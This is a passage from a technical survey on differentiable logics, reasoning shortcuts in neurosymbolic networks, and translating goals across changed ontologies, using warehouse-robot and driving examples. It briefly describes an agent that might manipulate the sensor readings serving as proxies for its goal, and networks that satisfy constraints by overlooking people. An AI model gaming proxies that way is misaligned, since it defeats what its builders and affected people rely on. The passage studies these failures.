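Suppose the robot must keep clear of a pallet and of a person, and these conditions have the values 0.5 and 0.6. If training raises the second value to 0.9, the Gödel value of the conjunction stays at 0.5, so the improvement doesn't reduce the loss. The product value rises from 0.30 to 0.45. But product logic gives "p and p" the value 0.25 when p is 0.5, although "p and p" means the same as p. The loss therefore changes if an engineer includes the same rule twice because it appears in two documents.

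Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, studied this problem for robots that learn from formulas of signal temporal logic (STL). They considered several properties that "and" might have, including these three:

- *Idempotence*: "p and p" has the same value as p.
- *Associativity*: "(p and q) and r" has the same value as "p and (q and r)".
- *Shadow-lifting*: when all the conjuncts have the same nonzero value, the value of the conjunction increases at a positive rate as any one of them increases.

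No differentiable "and" can be associative, idempotent and shadow-lifting. Suppose three conjuncts have the values 1, 1 and 1 + ε, where ε is small and positive. Grouping the first two and applying idempotence reduces the conjunction to "1 and 1 + ε". If the values are instead 1, 1 + ε and 1 + ε, grouping the last two gives the same result, so the two conjunctions are equal. But shadow-lifting requires the second conjunction to have a higher value, because its middle conjunct is higher and the other two are unchanged.

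The last step assumes that the effects of small increases add up, which is true wherever the function is differentiable. Varnai and Dimarogonas give the example in a brief remark, not a formal theorem. Ślusarz and colleagues report that the proof fails in their common language and leave the claim as a conjecture. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) describe it as proven in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*.

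Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that "and" can't be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. On their scale, a formula is true if its value is at least 0 and false if it is negative, and "sound" means that the sign is always right. Suppose one conjunct is exactly 0 and the other is positive. Any decrease in the first makes the conjunction false, so by continuity the conjunction must be 0, however large the other conjunct is. Starting from 0 and 0, raising either conjunct alone therefore has no effect. For a smooth function, raising both by a tiny ε must also have no effect to first order. But idempotence requires the value to rise by ε, since the conjunction of two equal values must equal that value.

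Their own "and" gives up associativity. It is smooth wherever one conjunct is smaller than all the others, but not everywhere. For positive values, it is a weighted average in which smaller conjuncts count for more. With one setting of its parameter, 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.55, while 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.62, so raising the second conjunct raises the result. "p and p" has the same value as p, but the value of "0.5 and 0.5 and 0.9" depends on the grouping. Combining the two 0.5s first gives 0.62, while combining 0.5 with 0.9 first gives about 0.55.

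All these rules calculate the value of a conjunction from the values of its conjuncts alone. Two other methods, semantic loss and DeepProbLog, calculate the probability that the whole formula is true, so "p and p" correctly gets the same probability as p. Both can require a lot of computation because they implicitly list every way of making the formula true. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) compared against them on only one of its four tasks because they were intractable on the other three.

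### Does zero loss mean that the formula is true?

A differentiable logic is *sound* if a formula with the best possible value is always true. DL2 is sound for formulas without negation. The penalty for "a ≤ b" is zero only if the comparison is true. Penalties are never negative, so a sum of two penalties is zero only if both are zero. A product of two is zero only if at least one is zero. Applying these facts step by step, from the comparisons up to the whole formula, proves soundness.

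Łukasiewicz logic is unsound as a training loss, because the loss can be zero when the constraint is violated. Suppose a robot must park at least 5 metres from at least one of two fire exits, but parks 3 metres from both. A common rule for fuzzy comparisons divides the shortfall by the sum of the required and actual distances and subtracts the result from 1, so each distance requirement has the value 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Łukasiewicz "or" adds the two values and caps the total at 1, which makes the loss zero.

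*Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) provides soundness proofs checked by Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. The table below lists the results and the properties of "and". The last row is Varnai and Dimarogonas' system.

| System | Sound | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Product | yes | no | yes | yes |
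| Łukasiewicz | no | no | yes | no |
| DL2 | without "not" | no | yes | yes |
| STL | without "not" | yes | no | yes |

Negation causes trouble for STL because a statement and its negation can both count as true. For example, "3 = 3" has the value 0, which counts as true, and its negation has the value −0, which is also 0. The Coq work also exposed mistakes in earlier proofs on paper, including an attempt to prove a generalisation of Łukasiewicz logic sound by analogy with the other fuzzy logics.

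The newer formalisation by Affeldt and colleagues extends this work. Its soundness theorems show that certain proof rules, including those for Łukasiewicz logic, respect the degrees of truth. They do not show whether the newly formulated logics agree with ordinary true and false, which Affeldt and colleagues leave for future work.

Affeldt and colleagues also redefine "not" in Gödel and product logic to fit an algebraic theory, so that "not a" is 1 if a is exactly 0, and 0 otherwise. With *enter* at 0.8 and *occupied* at 0.7, the robot's constraint then has the value 0, and small changes to either number leave it at 0, so training can't use such a loss. An engineer who chooses "product logic" therefore also needs to check which definition of "not" it uses.

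Soundness applies only at exactly zero loss, which training may never reach. In product logic, when the robot is parked too close to both fire exits, the requirement has a value of 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.5625 = 0.9375. With ten exits, all 3 metres from the robot, the value would be about 0.999999, though the requirement would still be false. Adding more exits can make the loss arbitrarily small. Gödel logic gives 0.75 for any number of exits, because it takes the maximum.

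A true formula may also have a positive loss, so the converse of soundness can fail too. In an example from Ślusarz and colleagues, "5 ≤ 3" gets the value 0.75, so its negation, which is true, gets only 0.25. Training would therefore keep adjusting a network that already satisfied the constraint.

### When the main task outweighs the constraint

A network usually has a main task, such as recognising objects or imitating drivers, and the constraint adds a second loss. Ślusarz and colleagues combine them as

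total loss = α × task loss + β × logical loss

where the engineer chooses the weights α and β. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1. A policy with a task loss of 0.20 that never violates the constraint has a total loss of 0.20. Another policy imitates the drivers more closely, with a task loss of 0.10, but has a logical loss of 0.5. Its total is only 0.15, so training prefers it. The constraint has become a price that the policy can pay for better imitation.

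Raising β to 1 reverses the order, with totals of 0.20 and 0.60. But a very large β makes the task loss almost irrelevant, and a policy that never moves satisfies ¬(enter ∧ occupied) perfectly.

*Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) found that the choice of weight was crucial. With a poor choice, rules that should do badly, such as Gödel implication, could outperform those that should do best. A comparison that uses the same weight for every logic may therefore mostly show which logic that weight suits.

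### Inputs that training never used

Many constraints apply to every possible input. For example, engineers may want the camera network's occupancy estimate to change by at most δ whenever no pixel changes by more than ε. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, changing each pixel by at most one level can produce up to 3⁷⁸⁴ (about 10³⁷⁴) different images. If a sound logic gives zero loss on a million of them, the constraint holds for that million but could fail on any of the others.

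The training method used with DL2 searches for the allowed image with the highest loss, then reduces the loss on that image. Ideally, this would minimise the maximum loss over all allowed images, but the search may miss the worst one. Ślusarz and colleagues instead used random samples in their preliminary tests on a small network that classified handwritten digits. A guarantee for every allowed image requires a separate proof about the trained network.

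How a logic handles "for all" can also change the meaning of a formula. Ślusarz and colleagues give "for all x" the value of the formula in the worst case. Suppose requirement A has the value 0.5 on one image and 1 on another, and requirement B has the values 1 and 0.5. In product logic, "for all images, A and B" has the value 0.5, because the conjunction is 0.5 on each image. But "A for all images, and B for all images" has the value 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two formulas are equivalent in ordinary logic, but of the systems Ślusarz and colleagues compare, only Gödel logic always gives them the same value.

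### What happens in training

*Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* found that every logic it tested made networks satisfy the constraint significantly more often than ordinary training did, but slightly reduced the accuracy of their predictions. Fuzzy logics did better than DL2 on a constraint with an implication, while DL2 was slightly ahead on another constraint. The way the results were selected somewhat favours the logics, because the researchers chose the weight with the best combined score for each logic and then reported the best moment in the last ten passes through the training data.

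*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) compares fuzzy logics on a standard task in which a network learns to read handwritten digits from examples labelled only with their sums. Product logic reached 91.7% accuracy on individual digits, compared with 87.5% for Łukasiewicz and 82.9% for Gödel. Gödel's low score would make sense if its "and" ignores improvements to all but the weakest conjunct. These figures measure how well the network reads digits, but a network can satisfy a constraint while misreading them.

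The same paper tests for this with 6s and 9s. The training data contain no labels for one digit, for example 6. Instead, the network is trained with the constraint that if it classifies an image as a 9 after rotation, it must classify the original as a 6. A network can satisfy this constraint by never classifying the rotated image as a 9. The paper therefore measures separately how often the network does not classify the rotated image as a 9 and how often it correctly classifies the original as a 6.

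The robot's camera network could learn to satisfy the rule "if there is a person in the cell, the cell is occupied" in the same way, by missing the person. The rule is equivalent to "no person, or occupied". If *p* and *o* are the network's values for *person* and *occupied*, the loss in product logic is p × (1 − o). When p is 0.5 and o is 0.1, lowering p reduces the loss at a rate of 0.9, while raising o reduces it at a rate of 0.5. Unless the labelled examples counteract this, training pushes the network harder towards overlooking the person than towards marking the cell as occupied.

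Reported satisfaction rates also depend on what counts as satisfied. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* relaxes inequalities by a preset tolerance when it evaluates them. This is reasonable for a network whose outputs are never exact, but it means the reported rate is for a slightly weaker constraint.

### Institutions with degrees of truth

DL2's rules for ≤, "and" and "or" give a penalty of zero exactly when the formula is true, so they meet the satisfaction condition of institution theory if "satisfied" means "has a penalty of exactly zero". Under that definition, penalties of 0.001 and 1,000 both count as "not satisfied", and an institution needs degrees of truth to distinguish them.

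*Bisimilarity and refinement for hybrid(ised) logics* (2013) describes such an institution for fuzzy propositional logic. Its degrees form a *complete residuated lattice*. This is an ordered set in which every collection of degrees has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound, together with an "and" and a matching implication. In product logic, for example, "a implies b" is the largest degree whose product with a is at most b. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.3, the implication is 0.6. According to Affeldt and colleagues, Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product logic all have the required algebraic structure, and so does DL2 with a new implication. Varnai and Dimarogonas' system does not, because its "and" isn't associative.

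A sentence in this institution is a pair (ρ, p), which one can read as "ρ is true to degree at least p". Each pair is simply satisfied or not, so the usual definition of an institution still applies. Equivalently, one can write deg(M, ρ) for the degree to which ρ is true in a model M, and require

deg(M′|φ, ρ) = deg(M′, φ(ρ))

for every change of vocabulary φ. If the two degrees differed, some threshold p would be met on one side and not on the other, so the pairs would violate the ordinary condition. The equation holds for fuzzy propositional logic because renaming symbols doesn't change the arithmetic. For a comorphism, the corresponding condition is deg(β(M′), ρ) = deg(M′, α(ρ)).

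This repairs the theory for translations that preserve degrees exactly, but it doesn't measure how large the error is in other translations. When the robot is too close to both fire exits, the requirement about them has degree 0 in two-valued logic and 0.9375 in product logic. The equation fails, but it would also fail if the degrees differed by only a millionth. Even an exact translation only matches each model M′ with β(M′), and doesn't limit how much a formula's degree can change if the camera network's value for *occupied* is off by 0.01.

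A more useful condition for learned modules might allow an error of up to ε:

|deg(β(M′), ρ) − deg(M′, α(ρ))| ≤ ε

An engineer could then guarantee degree p in the source by requiring p + ε in the target. In a chain of such translations, the total error would be at most the sum of the individual errors. An arXiv search for an approximate comorphism found only exact definitions, such as the one in *Integrating deduction and model finding in a language independent setting* (2022), though a single search could have missed an approximate one.

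Any such definition would have to deal with long formulas, such as "always", which is an "and" over all the steps of a run. Suppose the constraint ¬(enter ∧ occupied) should have the value 1 at each of 100 steps, but small errors in the network reduce it to 0.99. The minimum rule still gives "always" the value 0.99, but the product rule gives it 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and less than 0.0001 over 1,000 steps.

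## Do a learned module's symbols mean what the specification says?

A network can satisfy a logical constraint on every training image while its symbols stand for the wrong things. The link between a symbol and what it stands for is the symbol's *grounding*, and in many hybrid systems nobody trains it directly. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a network turns an image into *concepts*, such as "red light" and "pedestrian", and fixed rules derive an answer, such as "stop", from those concepts. Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so engineers usually supply only the correct answers and let the network learn the concepts during training.

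In a *reasoning shortcut*, a hybrid system gives correct answers that comply with the rules but grounds its concepts incorrectly. In the standard example, a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that labels every pedestrian as a red light makes the car stop at exactly the right times, so its training loss can be as low as that of a correct network. Suppose someone then installs the same network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. If a person steps into the road during an emergency, the network labels them as a red light and the ambulance doesn't stop.

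More training images would not have prevented this, even if they covered every combination of lights and pedestrians, because the faulty network and a correct one give the same answer for each combination.

Some rules constrain a network's concepts even less. Marra and colleagues describe a network that reads handwritten digits and learns only from the rule that the digits it reads in the first two images must add up to the digit it reads in the third. The network can satisfy this rule by calling every image 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. This works only because the training data don't include the sum. If they gave the sum as 9, a network that called both of the first two digits 0 would be wrong.

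### Counting the alternatives

Suppose the training images for the car include all four combinations of red light and pedestrian, and the network always gives the same report for the same combination. The car then behaves correctly as long as the reports fit this table:

| In the scene | Reports that lead to the right answer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | 1 |
| Red light only | red light, pedestrian, or both | 3 |
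| Pedestrian only | red light, pedestrian, or both | 3 |
| Both | red light, pedestrian, or both | 3 |

There are 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to fill in the reports. The engineers intended one, and the other 26 are shortcuts.

A second task can exclude most of these shortcuts. Suppose the car must also sound its horn whenever there is a pedestrian. An image with only a red light now requires the report "red light", because the car must stop without sounding its horn. An image with a pedestrian allows either "pedestrian" or "both". That leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 maps from scenes to reports, which are the correct map and three shortcuts. These shortcuts are always right about pedestrians, so the ambulance could use the network safely. They can be wrong about red lights, but only when a pedestrian is present.

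Marconato and colleagues give a general formula for this count. It is the number of maps from true to reported combinations of concepts for which the rules give the right answer on every combination in the training data, minus one for the intended map. If the data contain all combinations and the network can learn any map, each group of M combinations with the same answer multiplies the number of maps by M^M, so the number grows quickly. With a third concept, "green light", and a rule that the car may go only if the light is green and there is no red light or pedestrian, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and there are 7⁷, or 823,543, maps.

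Better training data can reduce the number of shortcuts. Suppose, for example, that a network learns to read digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can get both right with a shortcut, reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. If engineers add the sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, no shortcut fits all four. The network must read 5 correctly to get the first new sum right, and the other sums then determine 3, 4 and 2.

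The network's design also affects which maps fit the training answers. Suppose the warehouse robot's camera network looks at two loading bays, and the training answer is whether exactly one of them is occupied. If the network processes both bays together, 16 maps give the right answers. If it must process each bay separately and in the same way, only two do: the correct map, and one that swaps *occupied* and *free* in both bays. The same swap led to a collision when it was part of the translation between the rule base and the planner, but here ordinary training could produce it. If the training answer is instead the number of occupied bays, the swapped network reports two for a pair of empty bays, so only the correct map remains.

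### When do the rules and data determine the concepts?

The formula counts only maps that assign one report to each combination. A network can also split its probability between concepts, for example by giving "red light" and "pedestrian" 0.5 each whenever the image shows a pedestrian. Under probabilistic methods such as DeepProbLog, every shortcut of this kind is a mixture of definite ones. If the count is zero, a network that fits the answers perfectly must therefore report the right concepts. This theorem assumes that each image determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that data is effectively unlimited. It extends to fuzzy logics only if a mixture of combinations with different answers can never produce a fully confident answer.

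Another theorem covers networks that process several inputs separately and in the same way, as with the loading bays. Engineers can test the rule by giving it the same value for every input and checking that each value produces a different answer. Sums of two digits pass, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on are all different. "Exactly one bay is occupied" fails, because it is false both when the two bays are occupied and when both are free. If a rule passes, the network's errors about concepts disappear as its errors about answers do, but possibly much more slowly. For sums of two digits, making wrong answers 100 times rarer lowers the guaranteed upper limit on misread digits by a factor of only about 10.

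*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the question as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which the unknowns are the meanings of the network's outputs and must obey given rules. A solution is a dictionary that assigns a concept to each output. Suppose four outputs must stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, with the first and last adding up to 3 and the middle two also adding up to 3. Eight dictionaries satisfy these rules. One gives the intended meanings, and the other seven are shortcuts.

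They prove that if only one dictionary satisfies the rules, then swapping any two concepts in it must break a rule. The rule "stop for a red light or a pedestrian" fails this test, because it still holds after the two concepts are swapped. But passing the test doesn't guarantee a unique dictionary. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each to be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. The dictionaries (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy the rules. Shifting every value by one turns each dictionary into another, but swapping two values never does.

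Deciding whether the intended dictionary is the only solution is coNP-complete, so it is as hard as proving that a propositional formula can never be true. Even so, a standard solver took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmarks with up to 21 outputs. On the four benchmarks that use digits, it found between 1 and 35 shortcuts. On two driving benchmarks, it stopped at a preset limit of 10,000 shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues represented the driving rules with only a few synthetic examples, so the full training data might exclude many of these shortcuts.

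Requiring every concept to appear exactly once in the dictionary removed all shortcuts from two of the eight benchmarks. One of them, MNIST-Half, trains a network on four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Without the requirement, a network can satisfy these sums by reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. The requirement rules this out because 2 and 4 are both read as 3.

### Do symmetries explain the alternatives?

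The shift from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0 is a *symmetry*, a change of values that turns every solution into another solution. Takemura and colleagues use symmetries to explain why rules have several solutions. If a symmetry relates two shortcuts, researchers may be able to treat them as two versions of the same failure.

Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, points out that their definition applies a single change of values to every output, which makes no sense when one output is a colour and another is a shape. In the benchmark CLE4EVR, two objects must match in colour, shape and material. To apply the definition anyway, Xu numbered the values of each attribute and padded the shorter lists. Symmetries then failed to relate 90.91% of the pairs of solutions, and which shapes counted as interchangeable depended on their order in a configuration file. When Xu let each output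 have its own change of values, symmetries related every pair.

For yes-or-no concepts, Xu proves that symmetries of this kind relate all the solutions if and only if the solutions are those of a set of parity equations, such as "an odd number of these three concepts are true". The car's rule isn't of this form. Three combinations mean "stop", and any symmetry that flips one or both concepts would have to divide them into pairs, which is impossible with three. The only symmetry is therefore the one that changes nothing, and it explains none of the alternatives. Swapping red lights with pedestrians does preserve the rule, but Xu's definition excludes it because it exchanges two outputs instead of changing the values of each one.

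Symmetries help classify shortcuts, but a shortcut that comes from a symmetry can be as dangerous as any other. For example, swapping *occupied* and *free* in both loading bays is a symmetry of "exactly one bay is occupied", but a robot that relied on the swapped reports would drive into the occupied bay.

### What training selects

If several maps fit the training answers equally well, the loss does not favor the intended one. Marconato and colleagues cite many experiments in which networks trained in the standard way learned shortcuts, though they note that it is hard to estimate how often this happens in real applications.

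Xu examined which errors occur when networks learn to read handwritten digits from the results of arithmetic, with ten training runs per task. In 40,000 test cases, the networks misread a digit and still got the right answer 94 times, always in multiplications with the result 0. A single misreading can leave such a product unchanged, as when a network reads 0 × 7 as 0 × 3. For any other result, two misreadings would have to cancel out, as when a network reads 6 × 6 as 4 × 9. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 had the role of 0, all such cases occurred with 7 instead.

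These were occasional errors by networks that read most digits correctly, unlike the systematic confusion of pedestrians with red lights. Xu calculated that the networks would have made 6.2 such errors per run if they had misread the two digits independently, but they made 9.4. One likely reason for the excess is that training doesn't penalise a misread digit next to a 0.

The robot's constraint ¬(enter ∧ occupied) has the same weakness. When *enter* is false, the constraint is true whatever the network outputs for *occupied*. Training on the constraint alone therefore gives the network no information about cells that the robot doesn't enter.

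The rule can also make some concepts easier to learn than others. Suppose a network sees two digits and the training answer is the larger one. An answer of 0 is the most informative, because both digits must then be 0. But if engineers choose the digits at random, only 1 pair in 100 has that answer, while 19 have the answer 9. The network therefore learns to recognise 9 more easily than 0. If the engineers instead include the same number of examples of each answer, 0 becomes easier to recognise than 9.

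Shortcuts also arise when agents learn from temporal formulas. In one experiment that Marconato and colleagues review, an agent in a grid world must visit a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it reaches a door, and must always avoid lava. Engineers state the task in finite-run LTL, and the agent must learn from rewards which image shows which object. It can mistake the pickaxe for the gem and the gem for the pickaxe without losing any reward. The formulas that researchers commonly use for such agents turned out to allow extremely many such shortcuts. These shortcuts did no harm while the agent had only one task, but they can cause errors when it reuses the concepts in another task, such as one that requires it to fetch the gem first.

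### How well do the remedies work?

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in some training images and penalise the network for getting them wrong. According to the review by Marconato and colleagues, this removed all shortcuts in tests with handwritten digits and with simple generated scenes, but not on BDD-OIA, a benchmark of real dashcam images. Another version needs labels for only a few typical examples of each concept, and the network classifies new images by their similarity to these. It succeeded and failed on the same tests.

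Takemura and colleagues tested a related remedy on the rules themselves. Their program adds facts of the form "this output means pedestrian" until only one dictionary is left. The digit benchmarks needed one or two such facts. BDD-OIA needed 21, one for each output, so engineers would have to supply the whole dictionary. The program never succeeded on the other driving benchmark. This is puzzling because that benchmark also has 21 outputs, and fixing all 21 meanings leaves only one dictionary by definition.

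Training on several tasks at once helps if the tasks distinguish the right concepts. If engineers train a network on the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 and also ask which digit in each sum is larger, it can still answer everything correctly by reading 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Marconato and colleagues recommend asking for the product instead of the comparison. Three unintended readings would still give the right answers, although they state that only the intended one does. The network can exchange 4 with 5, exchange 2 with 3, or do both, because neither sums nor products depend on the order of the digits. Asking for the sum, the product and which digit is larger would exclude all three.

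*Reconstruction* adds a second network that must rebuild the image from the concepts the first network reports. This discourages shortcuts that merge different things. For example, if the first network reads both 2 and 5 as 4, the second has no information about which of the two to draw. But reconstruction doesn't prevent the first network from consistently swapping two concepts, since the second can learn the same swap. It is also hard to apply to street scenes, where rebuilding a pedestrian requires separating the person from the background.

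Engineers could also give the network less opportunity to confuse concepts. If one part of the car's network received only image regions containing traffic lights and another received only those containing people, the network would have no shortcut for satisfying the rule "red light or pedestrian". This would require first locating the traffic lights and people in each image. Existing object detectors can do this, but their mistakes would enter the training data.

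An *ensemble* detects shortcuts without removing them. The bears method trains several networks on the same task so that they tend to learn different concepts. One network might classify pedestrians as red lights, while another classifies red lights as pedestrians. Averaging their outputs gives uncertain values for these two concepts but a confident value for "green light", on which the networks agree. In experiments, five to ten networks were enough, and bears identified unreliable concepts better than other ways of estimating uncertainty. Engineers can then spend their labelling budget on the concepts that the ensemble marks as uncertain.

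A single network often can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because many designs give each concept a separate probability. Suppose the answer is that exactly one of two loading bays is occupied, but the data don't show which. The network should give a probability of 0.5 to "only the first" and 0.5 to "only the second". If it gives each bay a separate 0.5 probability, it gives "both are occupied" a probability of 0.25, which contradicts the answer. Training therefore pushes such a network towards a confident choice that the data don't support.

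Engineers can use vision-language networks, which companies have already trained on captioned images, to label concepts such as pedestrians and red lights automatically, but this does not fully solve the problem. Marconato and colleagues expect these networks to help with elementary concepts such as colours and shapes, but they cite recent studies in which the networks failed to recognise some basic visual concepts. Marra and colleagues warn that a system can inherit mismatched meanings from the pretrained network that names its concepts. A related failure occurs when a language model invents concepts and writes a program that uses them to solve a task. The program can give accurate answers even though its concepts are poorly grounded.

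All these remedies assume that the rules are correct and fixed. If the system also learns its rules, it can have many more shortcuts, because errors in the rules can compensate for errors in the concepts. Labelling the concepts may then make them accurate but still leave the rules wrong.

### The camera network as a model map

When a camera network produces the rule base's records, the network becomes part of the model map on which a translation in institution theory depends. Let M be the correct record of a scene, and let m(M) be the record that the network produces. If the formulas stay the same, the satisfaction condition is:

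m(M) ⊨ ρ if and only if M ⊨ ρ

The network preserves meaning only if this holds for every sentence ρ. Training on answers tests it only for the sentences that determine those answers. The car's training tests one sentence, "red light ∨ pedestrian", and all 27 maps pass. The map that swaps red lights and pedestrians fails for the sentence "pedestrian", which the training doesn't test. No shortcut could pass for every sentence, because each symbol is itself a sentence and only the intended map preserves the truth of every symbol.

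Neither reading the formulas nor giving them to a theorem prover can reveal which of the 27 maps the network has learned. Even a proof that the car always stops for pedestrians may be worthless if the proof's definition of "pedestrian" comes from the faulty network.

An engineer who discovers a shortcut may be able to correct the formulas. If the network has swapped two concepts, swapping their names in every formula restores the intended meaning. But if the network reports "red light" for every reason to stop, no formula based on its reports can distinguish a pedestrian from a red light. Marconato and colleagues note that matching learned concepts to the right names after training works only if the network has learned to distinguish the right things.

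Engineers can reply that they can supply the missing tests themselves instead of relying on the formulas. Concept labels test individual symbols, and each new task tests another sentence. If engineers know in advance how they will use the network, they need to preserve only the sentences those uses depend on. The ambulance, for example, needs reliable reports of pedestrians, and the car's horn already tests those reports.

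Takemura and colleagues need only two questions to find the right dictionary among the eight possible for the four outputs. They start by asking about the first output. If it means 0, the last must mean 3, which leaves two dictionaries, and asking about the second output decides between them. In the worst case, though, engineers have to ask about every output whose meaning is in doubt.

This calculation assumes that each of the network's outputs means the same thing in every image. A sufficiently flexible network may instead output the right concepts for the combinations that engineers have labelled and the wrong ones for the rest. To exclude every shortcut, engineers may therefore need labelled examples of every combination, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations.

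Even complete labels would not expose the camera network that learned to detect orange vests. It reports *occupied* correctly in every training image, so it passes the test for every sentence. The theorem about when a network must learn the right concepts doesn't rule it out either, because that theorem covers only inputs that can occur in training. Engineers would need an image of someone without a vest to distinguish this network from a correct one, and they couldn't tell from the rules or the labels that such an image is missing.

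## What if the learned module has no concept that matches the specification?

An engineer can test whether a network reports *occupied* correctly only if it has an output that is supposed to mean *occupied*, and many networks have none. Suppose the warehouse replaces its camera network with a newer one that sends the planner a list of 512 numbers for each image. The list may contain the information that a cell is occupied, but no single number stands for it, and retraining may change how the information is spread across the list. To keep the requirement □¬(enter ∧ occupied), the engineer must find out what, if anything, in the new network corresponds to *occupied*.

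### Moving a goal to a new set of states

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies a simple version of this problem. An agent predicts the effects of its actions with an *ontology*, which here means a set of possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. Its goal gives each state a number, the state's *utility*. If the agent adopts a more accurate ontology with different states, the old goal may no longer apply to anything. For instance, a goal of maintaining a certain temperature might define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then switches to quantum physics, its new ontology may not contain atoms at all.

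A goal about sensor readings would still apply after the switch, because the sensors stay the same. De Blanc objects that these readings are only a proxy for the changes in the world that the builders want, and that the agent might manipulate them. De Blanc instead looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The utility of a new state is the utility of the old state that φ assigns to it, or the probability-weighted average if φ assigns several old states. As in a comorphism, states are mapped from new to old, while the goal is carried from old to new. The two versions of the goal agree by definition for any φ, so the whole difficulty is choosing φ.

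De Blanc chooses two maps together, one from the new ontology to the old and one in the other direction. If we translate a new state into the old ontology, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back, the answer should be close to what the new ontology predicts directly. The same should hold when starting from an old state, and both ontologies should predict similar sensor readings. A program adjusts the two maps to minimize the total mismatch.

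In the paper's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The program found this map:

| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
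| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The goal carries over as hoped, so the new rightmost cell has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. If the charger is at the right end of the corridor, the warehouse robot will still find it.

Other requirements translate less well. Suppose the robot must stay out of old cell 3 because a fire door opens into it. The map then forbids new cell 4 completely and new cell 3 by about half. Old cell 3 was both the third from the left and the second from the right, and in the longer corridor these are different cells. The fire door opens into one of them, but neither ontology contains the information needed to tell which.

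Even the small difference between 0.503 and 0.496 is arbitrary. Reflecting the corridor doesn't change the criterion, so the mirror image of this map, with the two probabilities swapped, has exactly the same score. The program also got stuck at several different maps, and the table shows the best of ten runs.

The criterion can also fail to distinguish things that matter. Suppose the old and new ontologies both record whether a sealed crate contains glass or books, but nothing the robot does or sees depends on which. A map that swaps glass and books then scores as well as one that preserves them, and "deliver the glass first" may become "deliver the books first". De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

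### Cases that the old goal never covered

Sometimes the old goal leaves the answer open, however much is known about the two ontologies. The tutorial *Ontology identification* describes an agent meant to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. If the agent discovers that atoms have nuclei, it could redefine carbon as any atom with six protons. It would then have to decide whether to count carbon-14, which has six protons but two more neutrons than the most common form of carbon. The tutorial compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of how much people should care about it, which someone who had met only humans and rocks would never have had to decide.

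The robot's engineers could face the same kind of question. The old camera network had one value for *occupied*, while the new one might separate people and pallets from puddles and hanging cables. Two translations of *occupied* could agree about every person and pallet but disagree about puddles, and the engineers would have to decide whether the robot may drive through one. The tutorial suggests that an agent in doubt ask its programmers, but adds that it might then be unsure what counts as a programmer in its new ontology.

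Refusing to change the ontology can also be dangerous. The tutorial describes an agent that can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms. To explain the results of quantum experiments, it would probably conclude that it lives in a simulation on a gigantic computer made of such atoms, and would try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. According to *Ontological crisis in humans*, people seem to manage by keeping their everyday ontology and goals and adding rules for consulting physics in limited circumstances. The warehouse could similarly keep the old network for the collision rule and use the new one for everything else, as long as the old one still works.

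### When two agents must share a variable

De Blanc's method searches for a translation. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one must exist. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as images of the same aisle from two cameras. Alice explains the connection between the images with a variable A, and Bob with a variable B. Alice wants to be certain that B determines A, even though she doesn't know which variable Bob uses.

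Two conditions matter:

- *Mediation*: once the value of the variable is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines the variable, and so does X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an approximate example. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk provide almost no information about a distant one.

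Wentworth and Lorell prove that if B satisfies mediation and A satisfies redundancy, then B determines A. Once the value of B is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent. But A can be calculated from either one alone, so the two calculations must always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so A has a single value for each value of B.

They also prove a converse. Suppose A and B both satisfy mediation and Alice knows nothing else about B. She can be certain that B determines A only if A is a natural latent. Bob could use all of X₁ as B, since X₁ trivially satisfies mediation, so for Alice to be certain, X₁ must determine A. The same argument applies to X₂, so A must satisfy redundancy.

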